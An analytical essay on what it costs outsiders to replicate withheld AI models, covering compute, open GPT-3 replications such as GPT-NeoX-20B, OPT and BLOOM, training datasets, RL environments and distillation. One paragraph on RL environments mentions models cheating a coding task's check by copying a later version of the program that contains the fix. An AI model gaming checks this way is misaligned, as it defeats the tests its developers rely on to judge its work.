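But the experiments are getting larger. Among improvements that took more than negligible compute, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than the price of computing fell. If that growth continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would take about $10^{24}$ FLOP, which would cost a little over $2 million at the price used here. Barnett notes that this would still be 10 to 100 times less than the training compute of the frontier models of 2025.

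Barnett's figures also leave out much of what a lab pays for. They cover the experiments that appeared in a successful paper, but not the failed attempts before it or the later work that confirmed the method at full size. They exclude the secret methods of closed labs and everything done after pre-training. An outsider trying to find the transformer in 2017 would have needed to know which of many possible designs to spend those 32 hours on. Barnett's cheap experiments are therefore compatible with OpenAI's expensive exploration, because testing one good idea can cost little even when it is expensive to find out which ideas work in a very large model.

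Kaplan and colleagues' own work shows how small experiments can mislead. Based on their results, they recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the earlier experiments. The two rules give similar results at that size, and the difference becomes clear only in larger runs. By 2023, following the Chinchilla rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7.

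Gundlach and colleagues found that large efficiency gains from better training methods depend heavily on scale. An earlier estimate was that such methods had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Even after adding estimates from other papers, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, across a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. By extending those curves, they could explain most of the historical gain, and they attributed 88% of the explained gain (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and the Chinchilla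 rule. The largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, so the figures for frontier scale are extrapolations.

If they are right, a secret recipe is most useful to someone who already has a lot of compute. A small group that learned a frontier lab's methods would gain relatively little from those that help only in huge runs. Secrecy would then mostly hold back other large developers, which is useful because the price of a final run doesn't stop them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the further possibility that developers found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. Researchers who could never afford a large run might look for different methods, and Barnett likewise thinks that strict limits on compute could push research towards ideas that need less.

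Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the effect of private methods in finished models. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. If a company's models consistently score higher than their compute and release date predict, the company probably knows something others don't.

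Compute explained 80% to 90% of the best models' performance, and the training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. A rival with a frontier lab's methods but not its chips would therefore still fall well short of the lab's best model. Methods made a much bigger difference below the frontier. The most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and the compute that major companies needed to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold.

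The results below the frontier are more relevant to replication, because an outsider copying a withheld model needs to match a fixed level of ability, not the best model in the world. If private methods can cut the compute needed for that by a factor of ten or more, an outsider without them needs a much larger final run, on top of the cost of exploration. But it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 60-fold figure to secret ideas.

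It also includes better datasets and help from stronger teacher models. A company that aims its training at exam-style questions will look efficient on a test like MMLU-Pro. Even within a single company, some models were 41 times as compute-efficient as others.

Keeping methods private could also slow down everyone behind the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up, and it usually assumes that improved methods are available to everyone. It acknowledges that catching up could become much slower if leading firms keep their improvements to themselves, though it would continue in the long run as long as the field still shares some progress.

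AI agents have reduced the work of writing code, and they may also reduce the compute needed for exploration. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research labour can make up for less research compute. In its baseline model, more labour can largely do so. But if progress depends on experiments at frontier scale, compute may remain the bottleneck no matter how many capable human or AI researchers a lab has.

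*TasteVal* (2026) measures how efficiently an AI system uses compute when it chooses experiments. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 did better when it spent more effort on reasoning. The most elaborate setup was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the model's ordinary maximum setting, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. The setup also raised the total cost by 53%. At that rate, extra reasoning makes sense for an outsider only if they can't get more chips, because renting chips would be a better use of the money.

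## Open replications of GPT-3 and the donated compute behind them

GPT-3 is the best historical test of premises 1 and 2. In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing the model's design and main training settings. It did not release the code, dataset or weights, but sold access to the model over the internet. Anyone outside OpenAI who wanted to reproduce the model had to write the code, collect the training text and find enough computing power for about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Several groups tried, including one with hardly any money, and their experience shows which of these tasks held them up.

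### How long replication took and what it cost

The most detailed account is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a set of case studies by Ben Cottier. He examined nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts. He called a model GPT-3-like if it was trained to predict text, took at least $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, and used all its weights for every token. Seven of the nine qualified. His test for a replication was stricter, requiring developers to train a model of the same design as GPT-3 from random weights and come within 2% of GPT-3's benchmark scores.

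OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, was the first explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 that met Cottier's 2% threshold. It only just did so, scoring about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. Cottier calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary and says he chose it partly because Meta had described its model as comparable to GPT-3. With a slightly stricter threshold, the first replication would have come later.

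Strong competitors needed much less than 23 months to build a model as good as GPT-3. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which was better, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. Naver in South Korea, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs and others followed in 2021. Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models before OPT-175B, but their developers were trying to improve on GPT-3 or adapt it to another language, and none made the weights widely available. He thinks DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, and lacked only the insight, which GPT-3 provided, that such large models would be so useful.

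Cottier also estimated what GPT-3 and its replication cost. The ranges in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute for the project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

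The figures for a whole project's compute are less reliable than those for the final training run, because Cottier estimated them by assuming that a project uses two to five times as much compute as its final run. He attributes most of the sevenfold fall in the price of the final run to better chips. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100, while Meta used the A100, which has 2.5 times the peak speed and more memory but cost about the same to rent in 2022.

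A team's experience also affects its compute bill. At 2022 rental prices, GPT-3's operations would have cost about $0.82 million on A100s that never sat idle. Cottier's model of a project's budget amounts to

$$\text{budget} = \$0.82\text{ million} \times \frac{K \times D}{U}$$

where $K$ is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, $D$ is the fraction of the full rental price that the team pays, and $U$ is utilisation. A leading lab that owns its chips and gets the run right almost at once might have $K = 2$, $D = 0.3$ and $U = 0.5$, and would need about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips for a year might have $K = 5$, $D = 0.63$ and $U = 0.3$, and would need about $8.6 million. Cottier guessed that four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it for $10 million.

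These inputs are rough guesses, but they suggest that the original argument should not group skill only with code. A team without skill also needs more compute, because more of its runs fail and its chips sit idle more often.

### What held smaller groups back

By September 2022 Cottier had found 13 GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3 itself. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with a university or a state body. As far as he could tell, no academic group, independent group, very small company or state laboratory had built one alone, though his survey would not have captured a secret government project.

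Cottier ranked access to compute as the main obstacle and engineering expertise as the second. He estimated that compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project (range 3 to 81), and that the dataset cost less still. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the importance of compute, because salaries don't fully reflect how hard it is to hire the few people who have trained such models before.

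Cottier also ranked the factors that helped. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities came first, sponsored compute second and free software for large-scale training third. NVIDIA had published Megatron-LM, a program for splitting a large model across many chips, and Microsoft had published a similar tool, DeepSpeed. Most teams outside the largest labs built on one or both. Where suitable code was missing, his best guess is that writing it delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI, a volunteer group, by two months. This supports premise 1, since two months is a small part of a two-year delay.

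### EleutherAI's borrowed chips

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord chat server, and most of its early members were software engineers and hobbyists. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, had withheld his copy of GPT-2 the year before. He still had free access to Google's TPU chips through the programme that had supported his earlier project.

The group used these chips to train two small models called GPT-Neo, released in March 2021, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, released that June. GPT-J took about five weeks to train on 256 TPU cores and, according to EleutherAI (2021), performed about as well as OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. But the group had calculated that training a model of GPT-3's full size on Google's TPUs would take more than two years, VentureBeat reported in early 2021.

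By then EleutherAI had a second sponsor, CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power and had offered GPUs for a GPT-3-scale model. No money changed hands. In return, EleutherAI promised to credit the company prominently, publish the weights and try to make a smaller version that would be cheaper to run. It hoped to finish by August 2021. By the middle of that year its code could handle a model with 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide chip shortage had delayed the hardware.

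CoreWeave's cluster of twelve servers, each with eight A100s, was ready in the autumn. The volunteers spent two weeks getting the network between the servers to work well. They trained for about two and a half months, until late January 2022, and produced GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports about 470 billion training tokens, so by the $6ND$ rule the run took about $5.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 18% of GPT-3's. At the reported speed, the same 96 chips would have needed more than ten months to match GPT-3's training compute.

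The shortage of chips also kept the team from testing different settings for the smaller model at full size, so they picked a learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) between the values OpenAI had published for two versions of GPT-3. Partway through training, they noticed that their code didn't normalise the data as they had intended, but it was too late to start again. Small experiments later suggested that the mistake did no harm. They concede that their settings were almost certainly not the best.

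The project also benefited CoreWeave, which had few machine-learning engineers of its own, by testing its hardware and showing it what customers with similar plans would need. CoreWeave (2022) announced the model on 2 February, and its joint venture GooseAI began selling access to it the same day. EleutherAI published the weights a week later.

Leahy no longer thought that withholding a model would achieve much. He told VentureBeat that convincing machine-written text would keep getting cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released anything. Black and colleagues argued that access to the weights would help safety researchers outside the big labs, and that the companies and governments able to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. The second argument is weaker than it looks because, even if companies and governments are the greater danger, publishing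 the weights does not limit what they can do, and it gives the model to individuals who could not have trained it.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

Cottier concluded that EleutherAI had failed to replicate GPT-3 because it could not get enough GPUs. Sid Black, the lead developer of GPT-NeoX-20B, told him that the group could probably have done it with more chips from CoreWeave. Black later put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40–50%. Cottier thought this was too confident, because the team had never tried a run of that size and would have run into unforeseen problems, but he still put the chance above 20%.

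In a later history of the group, EleutherAI presents the change of direction as a choice. It says that members had trained large models because researchers had no other way to get them. By the end of 2022, other organisations had released models as large as GPT-3, so EleutherAI could turn to the research it wanted to do with them, such as studying how they work inside. "This was always the plan," it writes. It also describes losing people to paid work. Many of the leaders left for jobs in the spring of 2022, several of them at Leahy's new company, Conjecture, and volunteers who have learned to train language models can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year elsewhere.

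These accounts are compatible because they explain different periods. Until early 2022, the group had publicly promised to build a GPT-3-scale model and had code that could handle one, but it had too few chips, so a shortage of compute best explains the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. After that, many of the group's people had left, and it soon had less reason to continue because better-supplied teams had built models of that scale.

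### Other sponsors and the first full-size open models

Meta did not need a sponsor and trained OPT-175B on 992 A100 GPUs rented from Microsoft Azure. Researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of them could qualify.

BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download, followed in July 2022. BigScience, a collaboration of academic, industrial and independent researchers organised around the company Hugging Face, built it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Two state research agencies provided computing time worth about €3 million. Hundreds of people contributed to the wider project, but according to one of its main engineers, the core engineering group had only about three. Stella Biderman, one of the leaders of GPT-NeoX-20B, also became heavily involved, bringing some of EleutherAI's expertise to a project that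 had the necessary compute.

The GLM-130B team at Tsinghua University in Beijing received an offer of compute on 26 April 2022 from Zhipu, a start-up with roots in the team's laboratory. The team spent another week testing and started training on 6 May. Zhipu now calls itself Z.ai and is one of the two companies whose accounts Denain and Wu analysed.

| Model | Chips | Training time | Who paid for them | What the payer gained |
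|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 256 TPU cores | 5 weeks | Google | Published work done on its chips |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 96 A100s | 2.5 months | CoreWeave | A test of its cluster and a model to sell access to |
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 33 days | Meta | A model of GPT-3's class for its own and outside research |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 384 A100s | 3.5 months | French state | A multilingual model trained on a public machine |
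| GLM-130B | 768 A100s | 2 months | Zhipu | A basis for its own chatbot |

Once BLOOM's weights were public, people could use the model without a sponsor. Rethink Priorities estimated that it cost $240 to rent enough hardware to run the model for a day and generate about 150 million words. A strong computer science graduate who had taken a course in language processing could set it up within three months.

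### Sponsored and pooled training since GPT-3

Sponsors have since supported much larger runs. In 2025 three projects released fully open models, which come with their training data and code as well as their weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, trained Olmo 3. A Stanford-led group trained Marin on TPUs from the same Google programme that had supported Leahy. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, on up to 4,096 chips of the centre's Alps machine.

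Other projects have tried to do without a single large sponsor by pooling chips over the internet. Internet connections are far too slow for chips to average their derivatives after every step, so for INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect finished in 2024, each site trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps before the sites exchanged compressed versions of their changes. About 30 contributors on three continents took part, with at most 112 H100s running at once. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B project reported a larger run of this kind, in which contributors earned cryptocurrency for useful work.

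The next table lists these models' training compute, estimated with the $6ND$ rule, alongside that of GPT-3 and the $10^{26}$ FLOP used earlier as a round figure for a large frontier run.

| Model | Source of compute | Training compute | Compared with GPT-3 | Share of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | Cloud company | 5.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.2 times | 0.06% |
| BLOOM (2022) | State | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.2 times | 0.4% |
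| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Pooled | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 0.2 times | 0.06% |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Non-profit | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 times | 1% |
| Marin 32B (2025) | Google | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 times | 1% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | State | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 times | 6% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Pooled | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.5 times | 0.5% |

Three years after BLOOM, Apertus used about 16 times as much compute. At the October 2026 rental price and 35% utilisation, its training run would cost about $14 million. In 2022, Cottier gave a 10% chance that a Western state agency would put $10 million or more into an academic group's language model within five years. Switzerland did so within three years, if computing time counts as funding.

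Apertus still used only about a sixteenth of the compute of the large frontier run. To close the gap, a sponsor would have to give roughly $200 million more and the universities would need tens of thousands of chips at once. The pooled runs are further behind, and they replace one large sponsor with many small ones because they depend on contributors who have expensive data-centre chips.

### Who can find a sponsor

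Premise 2 holds for GPT-3. Open software did not make the model cheap for EleutherAI to reproduce, and the group that had working code but too few chips produced a much smaller model. But the price of a training run is a poor guide to who can carry one out. None of the volunteers or academics in these cases paid it, because sponsors donated the compute, so a lack of compute stops only groups that no sponsor will back.

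Among the sponsors, Google and CoreWeave gained from work they could show to customers, and the French agencies gained from a public scientific project. Someone planning fraud or a cyberattack can't offer a sponsor either benefit without revealing the plan. A hostile government can pay for its own secret project, so the barrier should be strongest against criminals and other small groups that need secrecy. They are among the people a lab most wants to exclude when it withholds a model.

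The cost of compute protects against criminals only while every sponsored group also keeps its weights private. Criminals could not have trained GPT-3 in 2022, but from July of that year they could download BLOOM. A lab that relies on this cost therefore has to consider both what its adversaries can afford and what the richest sponsor would pay for an open copy. Sponsoring a copy of GPT-3 took only a few million dollars. A frontier model would take hundreds of millions, which is more than any donor or public agency in these cases has given for a single run, but a large company that decided to publish its weights could easily afford it.

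## What it costs to build a training dataset

EleutherAI ran short of chips in 2021 but had plenty of text, so premise 3 looks weak for models like GPT-3. Their datasets were cheap with or without open code. The premise fits today's models much better, because they learn from three kinds of data at very different prices. They learn from web text during pre-training, and afterwards from examples that people write or rate and from reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are tasks with an automatic check of success.

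### Web text

Few developers need to collect web pages themselves. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly copies billions of pages and lets anyone download them. The developer then extracts and filters the text, as students at Brown University did for OpenWebText, their imitation of GPT-2's training data. The developer pays for storage, processing and the engineers who decide what to keep. To choose between two filters, the engineers often train a small model on the output of each and compare the results, so part of the cost of a dataset is compute.

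Cottier estimated for Rethink Priorities that GPT-3's unprocessed dataset cost about $660,000 to produce (90% confidence interval $270,000 to $1.3 million), and that total compute cost 31 times as much (7 to 97 times). That ratio appears to be based on the compute cost of an average GPT-3-like project. It would be about 74 if based on his $49 million estimate for GPT-3 itself. The $660,000 excludes the cost of cleaning the text, but cleaning would have had to cost tens of millions of dollars for the data to cost as much as the compute.

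Outsiders could pay even less by using datasets that other people had published, such as OpenWebText, an early example. At the end of 2020 EleutherAI released The Pile, which combined 22 sources, including academic papers, code and books, and was roughly 20 times as large as OpenWebText. EleutherAI trained GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B on it. In 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens of filtered text from Common Crawl, or 50 times as many tokens as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. It also published a smaller selection of educational pages. To choose them, the team had a language model grade a sample of pages, then trained a program that needed much less compute to imitate those grades on the rest.

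The fully open models of 2025 used data on the same scale. The $6ND$ rule gives nearly 6 trillion training tokens for Olmo 3 and about 15 trillion for Apertus. Frontier labs keep their filters and mixtures secret, and these may well be better, but outsiders no longer have to start from raw web pages. Cottier had recommended that developers offer controlled access to large new datasets instead of publishing them, but developers of web-text datasets have mostly published theirs openly.

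Web text is cheap only because developers rarely pay the people who wrote it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, calculate what it would cost to commission the same amount of writing. They assume that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with virtually no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The cost of a trillion words is then

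$$\frac{10^{12}}{30 \times 60} \times \$3.85 \approx \$2.1\text{ billion}$$

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately set these numbers too low. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. Even so, for each of the 64 language models they studied, writing the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. For three of the ten organisations they looked at that train large models, writing the text would have cost more than a year's revenue.

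That argument concerns what developers owe writers. Someone replicating a model can copy existing text instead of commissioning a trillion words, and copying is nearly free unless the law or the website's owner restricts it.

### Copyright claims, licences and blocked crawlers

Since 2023, authors, newspapers and music publishers have sued AI developers for training on their work. Other owners, including The Atlantic, Vox Media and Reddit, have sold licences. Google's deal with Reddit reportedly costs about $60 million a year, about 90 times Cottier's estimate for all of GPT-3's raw text. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded about half a million pirated books. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, and buying and scanning a printed book costs far less than $3,000.

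Many website owners also try to keep out AI companies' crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors should stay away from a site. Compliance is voluntary, and Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that crawlers routinely ignore the file. But developers can obey it and still have a large dataset. The Apertus team removed text from sites that had opted out, including pages copied before the owner objected, and had 15 trillion tokens left.

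A more cautious developer can use only text in the public domain or under a permissive licence. Three collections of this kind, the Open License Corpus, Common Corpus and the Common Pile, each contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words. Kandpal and Raffel point out that the subjects and styles of these collections differ a lot from those of ordinary web text, and researchers still have to work out how best to train on them.

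All these costs fall on developers who operate in the open and have enough money to be worth suing. A group that trains a model in secret can take an old copy of Common Crawl, add a pirated library and ignore the licences. Copyright therefore makes lawful replication more expensive but does little to stop the people a lab worries about when it withholds a model.

### Examples that people write or rate

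After pre-training, a model can continue a text but often fails to do what a user asks. So developers pay people to write good answers for it to imitate, or to compare and grade its answers so that it can be trained to produce more of what the graders preferred. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes contractors who design tasks, write full solutions with explanations and mark the model's mistakes, typically on contracts of at least three months.

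Most of the cost of building a training dataset is people's time, and the work increasingly needs specialists. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a former recruitment start-up that now supplies AI labs with experts and training data, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of a US news report. At that average split, a lab would pay about $600 for each hour that earns an attorney $400.

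Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that in 2024 data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the compute for training leading models. They compared the total estimated revenue of major labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total compute cost of the final training runs for top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The compute total excludes the experiments before each final run and the cost of building data centres.

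The two totals therefore cover very different amounts of work. A labelling company's revenue comes from all its customers and projects, including models that are never released and tests of finished ones, while the compute total covers one run for each of a handful of models. The revenues are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote about $870 million for Scale AI in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. Vendor revenue also understates spending in one respect, because it excludes what labs pay people they hire directly. xAI has recruited its own tutors since it launched, and OpenAI is building an in-house team.

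An industry's yearly spending on data is better compared with its spending on R&D compute than with the cost of final training runs. In 2024, final runs made up about 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. If that share held for the other developers, Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 would fall to about 0.3. With MiniMax's share of 22.6%, it would be 0.7. On either assumption, labelling was a large expense but cost less than R&D compute.

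More recent accounts also show far more spending on compute than on data. 茄子 reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it (roughly $560 million) from companies that build foundation models. Anthropic alone spent 16 times that $560 million on compute and infrastructure in the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The comparison is uneven, since Mercor has several competitors and Anthropic's bill includes the cost of serving its customers.

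OpenAI forecast spending $500 million in one year to acquire training data, falling later to $200 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that the company expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025. The predicted fall in data spending now looks doubtful, because Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier.

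### RL environments

Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at fixing software. It can give the model a copy of a real program with a known fault and tools for editing the code, tell it to fix the fault, and then run the program's automated tests to see whether the fault is gone. The copy of the program and the tools are the environment, and the instruction and the tests make up the task.

Software can produce such tasks from public code almost unaided. The pipeline for SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, began with 450,000 proposed changes to about 30,000 GitHub projects, according to Kourabi and Patel. It kept changes that the project had accepted, that described the problem well enough and that came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each program. The pipeline then ran the tests before and after the human programmer's fix, and kept the task only if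 at least one test had failed before, every failing test passed afterwards and nothing else broke. Under 5% of the changes met these conditions, leaving 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks, also from GitHub.

Office work has no such archive. Engineers have to build an imitation of a website or a program such as Slack, and specialists have to write tasks for it. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build these environments about the market. The table combines the prices they collected with prices for user records from *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 about the boom in AI data companies.

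| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its automatic check | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A vendor's contract with a lab | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Record of one user's behaviour (China) | 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–440) |
| Record of a complete piece of work (China) | about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) |

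Much of the cost of a task goes into making its check hard to cheat. In a coding task, a model may find a later version of the program that already contains the fix and copy it. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to such cheating the most important sign of quality, and one founder said achieving it took many rounds of revision. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using the popular coding test SWE-bench Verified after an inspection of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

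Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. A model learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, so it learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted at least 2–3% of attempts to succeed, and one suggested dropping a task once around 70% do. The developer therefore has to keep buying harder tasks as the model improves. Managing the experts who write these tasks, and making sure they don't just get a chatbot to do the work, is apparently harder than finding them.

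Whether the tasks cost more than the compute depends on the model. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL training, more than most tasks cost to buy. Zhu and Kang find the opposite in two case studies, assuming that a person would charge about $100 to produce each example. SkyRL-SQL, a model for writing database queries, took $360 of compute for 600 examples, or 60 cents each, so the data would cost 167 times as much as the compute. MiniMax-M1 took about $500,000 of compute for about 140,000 examples, or $3.60 each, so the data would cost 28 times as much.

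The $100 figure is a guess, and MiniMax did not disclose what it spent on labelling. But the contrast makes sense, because a task costs the same to write whichever model is trained on it, while the cost of compute grows with the size of the model and the number of attempts. Data can easily be the main expense for someone who wants a small model for a single purpose, though compute is still the main expense for someone copying a frontier model.

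Labs' spending figures suggest that training environments cost them less than compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200–2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between half a million and five million tasks. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, and more than that in the first six months of 2026. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2026 was about $19 billion.

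Reliable totals for spending on environments alone are hard to find. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) reports that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data vendors, but doesn't give the share spent on environments. Vendors are also combining the data and environment businesses. In July 2026 Mercor bought an environment company, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*.

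Still, $1 billion is about 1,500 times Cottier's estimate of what GPT-3's raw text cost. This ratio overstates the difference for any one model, because a lab spreads a year's data purchases over several models and can reuse much of the data. But even $100 million would be beyond nearly every university and volunteer group, so premise 3 holds for recent models.

### Data that outsiders can't buy

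Rich competitors can buy the same dataset despite high prices. Barber and Denain found that vendors charge four to five times as much for exclusive access to an environment, so a lab that doesn't pay extra may be training on the same tasks as its rivals. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments did a lot to improve those labs' recent models. Mercor is planning an office in Asia to find more customers, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Poorer groups can use open collections, such as Prime Intellect's, or avoid some of the cost by training on a stronger model's outputs.

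Other data is hard to get at any price. A company with a popular product has logs of what its users asked for, what the model did and whether they accepted the result. Kourabi and Patel say that such data let the makers of Cursor and Windsurf, two coding tools, train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets, and has made products such as Gmail harder for outsiders to scrape. To collect similar data, an outsider would first have to build a popular product.

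Some logs are for sale, as the Chinese prices show. 虎嗅网 describes a founder with a profitable app who asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends. The friend advised giving up on products and selling data. Researchers have also published WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations whose users agreed to share them. But buyers can only get the logs on offer, which probably aren't the ones used to train the model they want to copy. Private code is similarly valuable. Kourabi and Patel think companies are buying failed start-ups just to get code that no other lab can turn into tasks.

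Unpublished laboratory measurements can be an even firmer barrier. Teams could rebuild AlphaFold 3 partly because the Protein Data Bank is public. If DeepMind had trained mainly on protein structures that drug companies keep private, the MIT students could still have rewritten the code in four months, but they would then have had to persuade those companies to share their data or determine thousands of structures by experiment. The same applies to dangerous biological data, which developers can deliberately leave out of open models.

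The price of making data like this is a bad measure of how well it is protected from copying, which is a problem for premise 4. An outsider with no laboratory, samples or permission may be unable to repeat even a set of measurements that cost little to make. But a dataset, like a model's weights, is also a file that someone can steal, and whoever gets a leaked copy gets years of work for free. 虎嗅网 reports that Mercor lost about four terabytes of data in a breach and that Meta suspended its work with the company.

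## Training on a closed model's outputs instead of building a dataset

An outsider who can't afford to pay lawyers and programmers for training examples may be able to get similar ones by questioning a model that has already learned from such experts and collecting its answers. Training another model on those answers is called distillation, and it is the strongest objection to premise 3. If distillation works well, an expensive dataset keeps others from copying a model only until the lab starts selling access to it.

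### Two meanings of distillation

The name comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who trained a small "student" model to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $p_T(v)$ and the student gives it $p_S(v)$, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

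$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into the", and the teacher assigns a probability of 50% to "glass", 30% to "bowl" and 10% to "jug". From this one position, the student learns that all three words are plausible and how likely each one is.

A company that sells access to a model usually shows customers only the text. The student's developer sees the word "glass" but not the probabilities, so training reduces $-\log p_S(\text{glass})$ instead. Averaged over many samples of the teacher's text, this loss matches Hinton's formula. But each sample carries much less information, so the student needs more text.

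*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) calls the text-only method "imitation" and points out that in Hinton's setting the developer also knows the teacher's design, settings and training data. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for today's practice. Most people still call it distillation.

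### From prompts to a trained student

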